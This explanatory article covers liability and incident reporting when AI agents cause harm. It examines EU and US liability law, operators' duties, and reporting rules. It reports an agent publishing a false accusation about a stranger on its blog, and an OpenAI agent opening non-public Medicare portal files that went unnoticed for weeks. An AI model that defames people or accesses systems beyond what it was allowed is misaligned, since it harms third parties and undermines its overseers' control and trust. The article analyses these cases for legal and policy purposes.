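The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a product must prove that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, which could help someone who cannot see an agent's logs.

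The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. It could therefore help someone whose family photographs an agent deleted. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or treat information as a product, so it would seldom help with a defamatory article, an unwanted email or a bad deal.

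Many hobbyists would also fall outside the directive, because it covers products that someone supplies or uses commercially. It also excludes free, open-source software that nobody develops or supplies as a business, which may protect OpenClaw's volunteers. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw could still be liable for defects in the whole product. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove that someone's fault had led to harm by an AI, but abandoned it in 2025. Legal claims over what an agent publishes therefore depend mostly on each country's own law.

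### Who should pay when nobody was watching

Suppose an operator gives an agent a blog, tells it to "do something useful online" and doesn't check what it posts for a week. During that week, the agent publishes a false accusation about a stranger. Lawyers disagree about how much the stranger should have to prove, and against whom.

Under strict liability, the operator would pay for harm their agent caused even if they had been careful. The operator chose to run the agent and may benefit from it, while the stranger it harmed had no say. The stranger would not have to find out whether the operator had ordered the article, which Shambaugh could not determine even after reading the operator's statement. Hawthorne suggests in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to outsiders, a rule based on carelessness may not be adequate, because some victims of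 a careful operator would get nothing.

Critics usually object that strict liability treats careful and careless operators alike and could discourage useful experiments. It also does little to make operators more careful when they have no money to pay damages. A law could require insurance, but operators who are already hard to find are the least likely to buy it.

Negligence would make the operator's liability depend on how well they supervised the agent. One traditional test, from the American judge Learned Hand, asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

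B < P × L

A precaution is worthwhile if its cost (B) is less than the amount by which it reduces the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the harm (L). Reading a 1,100-word post takes about five minutes, or $2.50 of an operator's time at $30 an hour. If a false accusation does $10,000 of harm, reading the post before publication is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of that harm by more than 1 in 4,000. An operator might not recognise every factual error, but would notice that an agent meant to be fixing code had written an attack on a named person.

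By this measure, the operator in the example was negligent if a reasonable person would have expected agents to do such things. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy thinks that jurors may see an agent's unexpected behaviour as evidence of inadequate safeguards. That would bring negligence closer to strict liability in practice. It would be fairer to judge operators by what they could have known beforehand and whether they had limited what the agent could publish.

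A third view is that the model provider should pay a share. The provider decides how the model is trained, can correct a fault for every customer at once, and usually has more money than a hobbyist. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that claimants may be able to sue several companies over one incident, and those companies could then make claims against one another. AB 316 also allows for this, because it lets defendants present evidence of other people's fault.

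Suppose a court put the damage at $10,000 and assigned 70% of the fault to the operator and 30% to the provider. If the operator could not pay, the stranger would receive $3,000 under a rule that each defendant owes only their own share, or $10,000 under a rule that either can be made to pay everything. The provider would object that it did not write the identity file, choose the subject or see what the agent published. A claimant would also need to know which provider's model wrote the article, and MJ Rathbun's operator switched between providers. The provider's share should be small if the operator had asked for scathing posts about named people, and larger if a model turned a vague but harmless instruction into an attack.

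Negligence seems sufficient to hold an operator liable for giving vague instructions and never checking the posts, because precautions would have taken so little effort. Strict liability would matter more for an operator who reviewed every post and still missed a plausible falsehood. The loss would then fall either on a stranger who did nothing or on an operator who took care but created the risk.

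### What an operator owes after harm

An operator who learns that an agent has harmed someone should pause it at once, including its heartbeat and scheduled jobs, but keep its files. An agent left running may overwrite the memory or identity file that would explain what happened. It may also repeat the behaviour, and after a complaint the operator can no longer claim that it was unforeseen.

The next step is to save dated copies of the logs, prompts, files and messages. In the US, people must preserve relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If someone deliberately destroys electronic records, a judge may tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to that person. Records can also help the operator. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* advises AI platforms to keep prompts and outputs, because a detailed trail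 can show good faith and may reduce punitive damages.

After saving copies, the operator can take a false article down and post a correction at the same address. MJ Rathbun's apology was a poor substitute because the agent published it separately and left the original online. If the falsehood went out by email, the correction should go to everyone who received it. Bloomberg Government warns that courts are likely to treat a failure to act after a complaint as evidence of reckless disregard. The operator can remove an article and still preserve the evidence, and even the GDPR's right to have data deleted exempts records needed for a legal claim.

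The operator should also tell the person harmed what happened, which accounts the agent used and whether it has stopped, and give them a way to reply. There is no general legal duty to do this for every kind of harm, but the victim may not know everything the agent did, and a prompt warning can limit the damage.

### The Medicare portal

A well-resourced laboratory can also be slow to notify the people affected. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, learned of this 12 weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents the government released to parliament.

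| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opened the files. It was early on 19 June in eastern Australia. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, having found it in a review of past agent runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff noticed the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
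| 24 September | The Australian government announced the breach. |

For about eight weeks, OpenAI seems not to have known what its agent had done. A duty to report could not have fixed that failure of monitoring. OpenAI then knew for at least four weeks without telling the Australian government. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

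Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He also said that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that this had allowed it to alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. If so, the monitoring helped more than any rewording of OpenAI's emails could have.

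OpenAI probably committed no crime under current Australian law, according to Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Australian reporting. The federal police did not investigate because nobody had made a formal report. A government review recommended considering a new offence for companies that fail to take all reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants executives to face criminal liability because he doubts fines would deter rich companies.

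### Who has to report an incident

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says they acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report. The government plans to introduce a mandatory scheme in parliament in 2027. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, but that the deadline is still unclear.

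Other reporting duties already exist, but they cover different incidents.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to property | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
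| GDPR, Article 33 | Whoever controls the personal data, which can include a private operator | Breaches of personal data, unless they are unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |

Based on OpenAI's account, the Medicare breach probably would not have met any of these definitions, because it caused no physical harm and exposed no patient records. Even if it had, the reports would have gone to regulators in Europe or California, not to the Australian agency whose files the agent opened. The GDPR requires organisations to inform people affected by a breach only if it puts them at high risk. That duty falls on whoever controlled the data, which is normally the organisation that was broken into.

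The EU AI Act and SB 53 rules in the table apply to companies that develop models, so a hobbyist running an OpenClaw agent has no duty to report under either. The GDPR matters more to private operators. If an agent emails its contacts a file of other people's personal details, its operator may have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. An operator who never reads the logs could therefore report the breach months after it happened and still meet the deadline. But they might have broken the GDPR's separate requirement to keep personal data secure.
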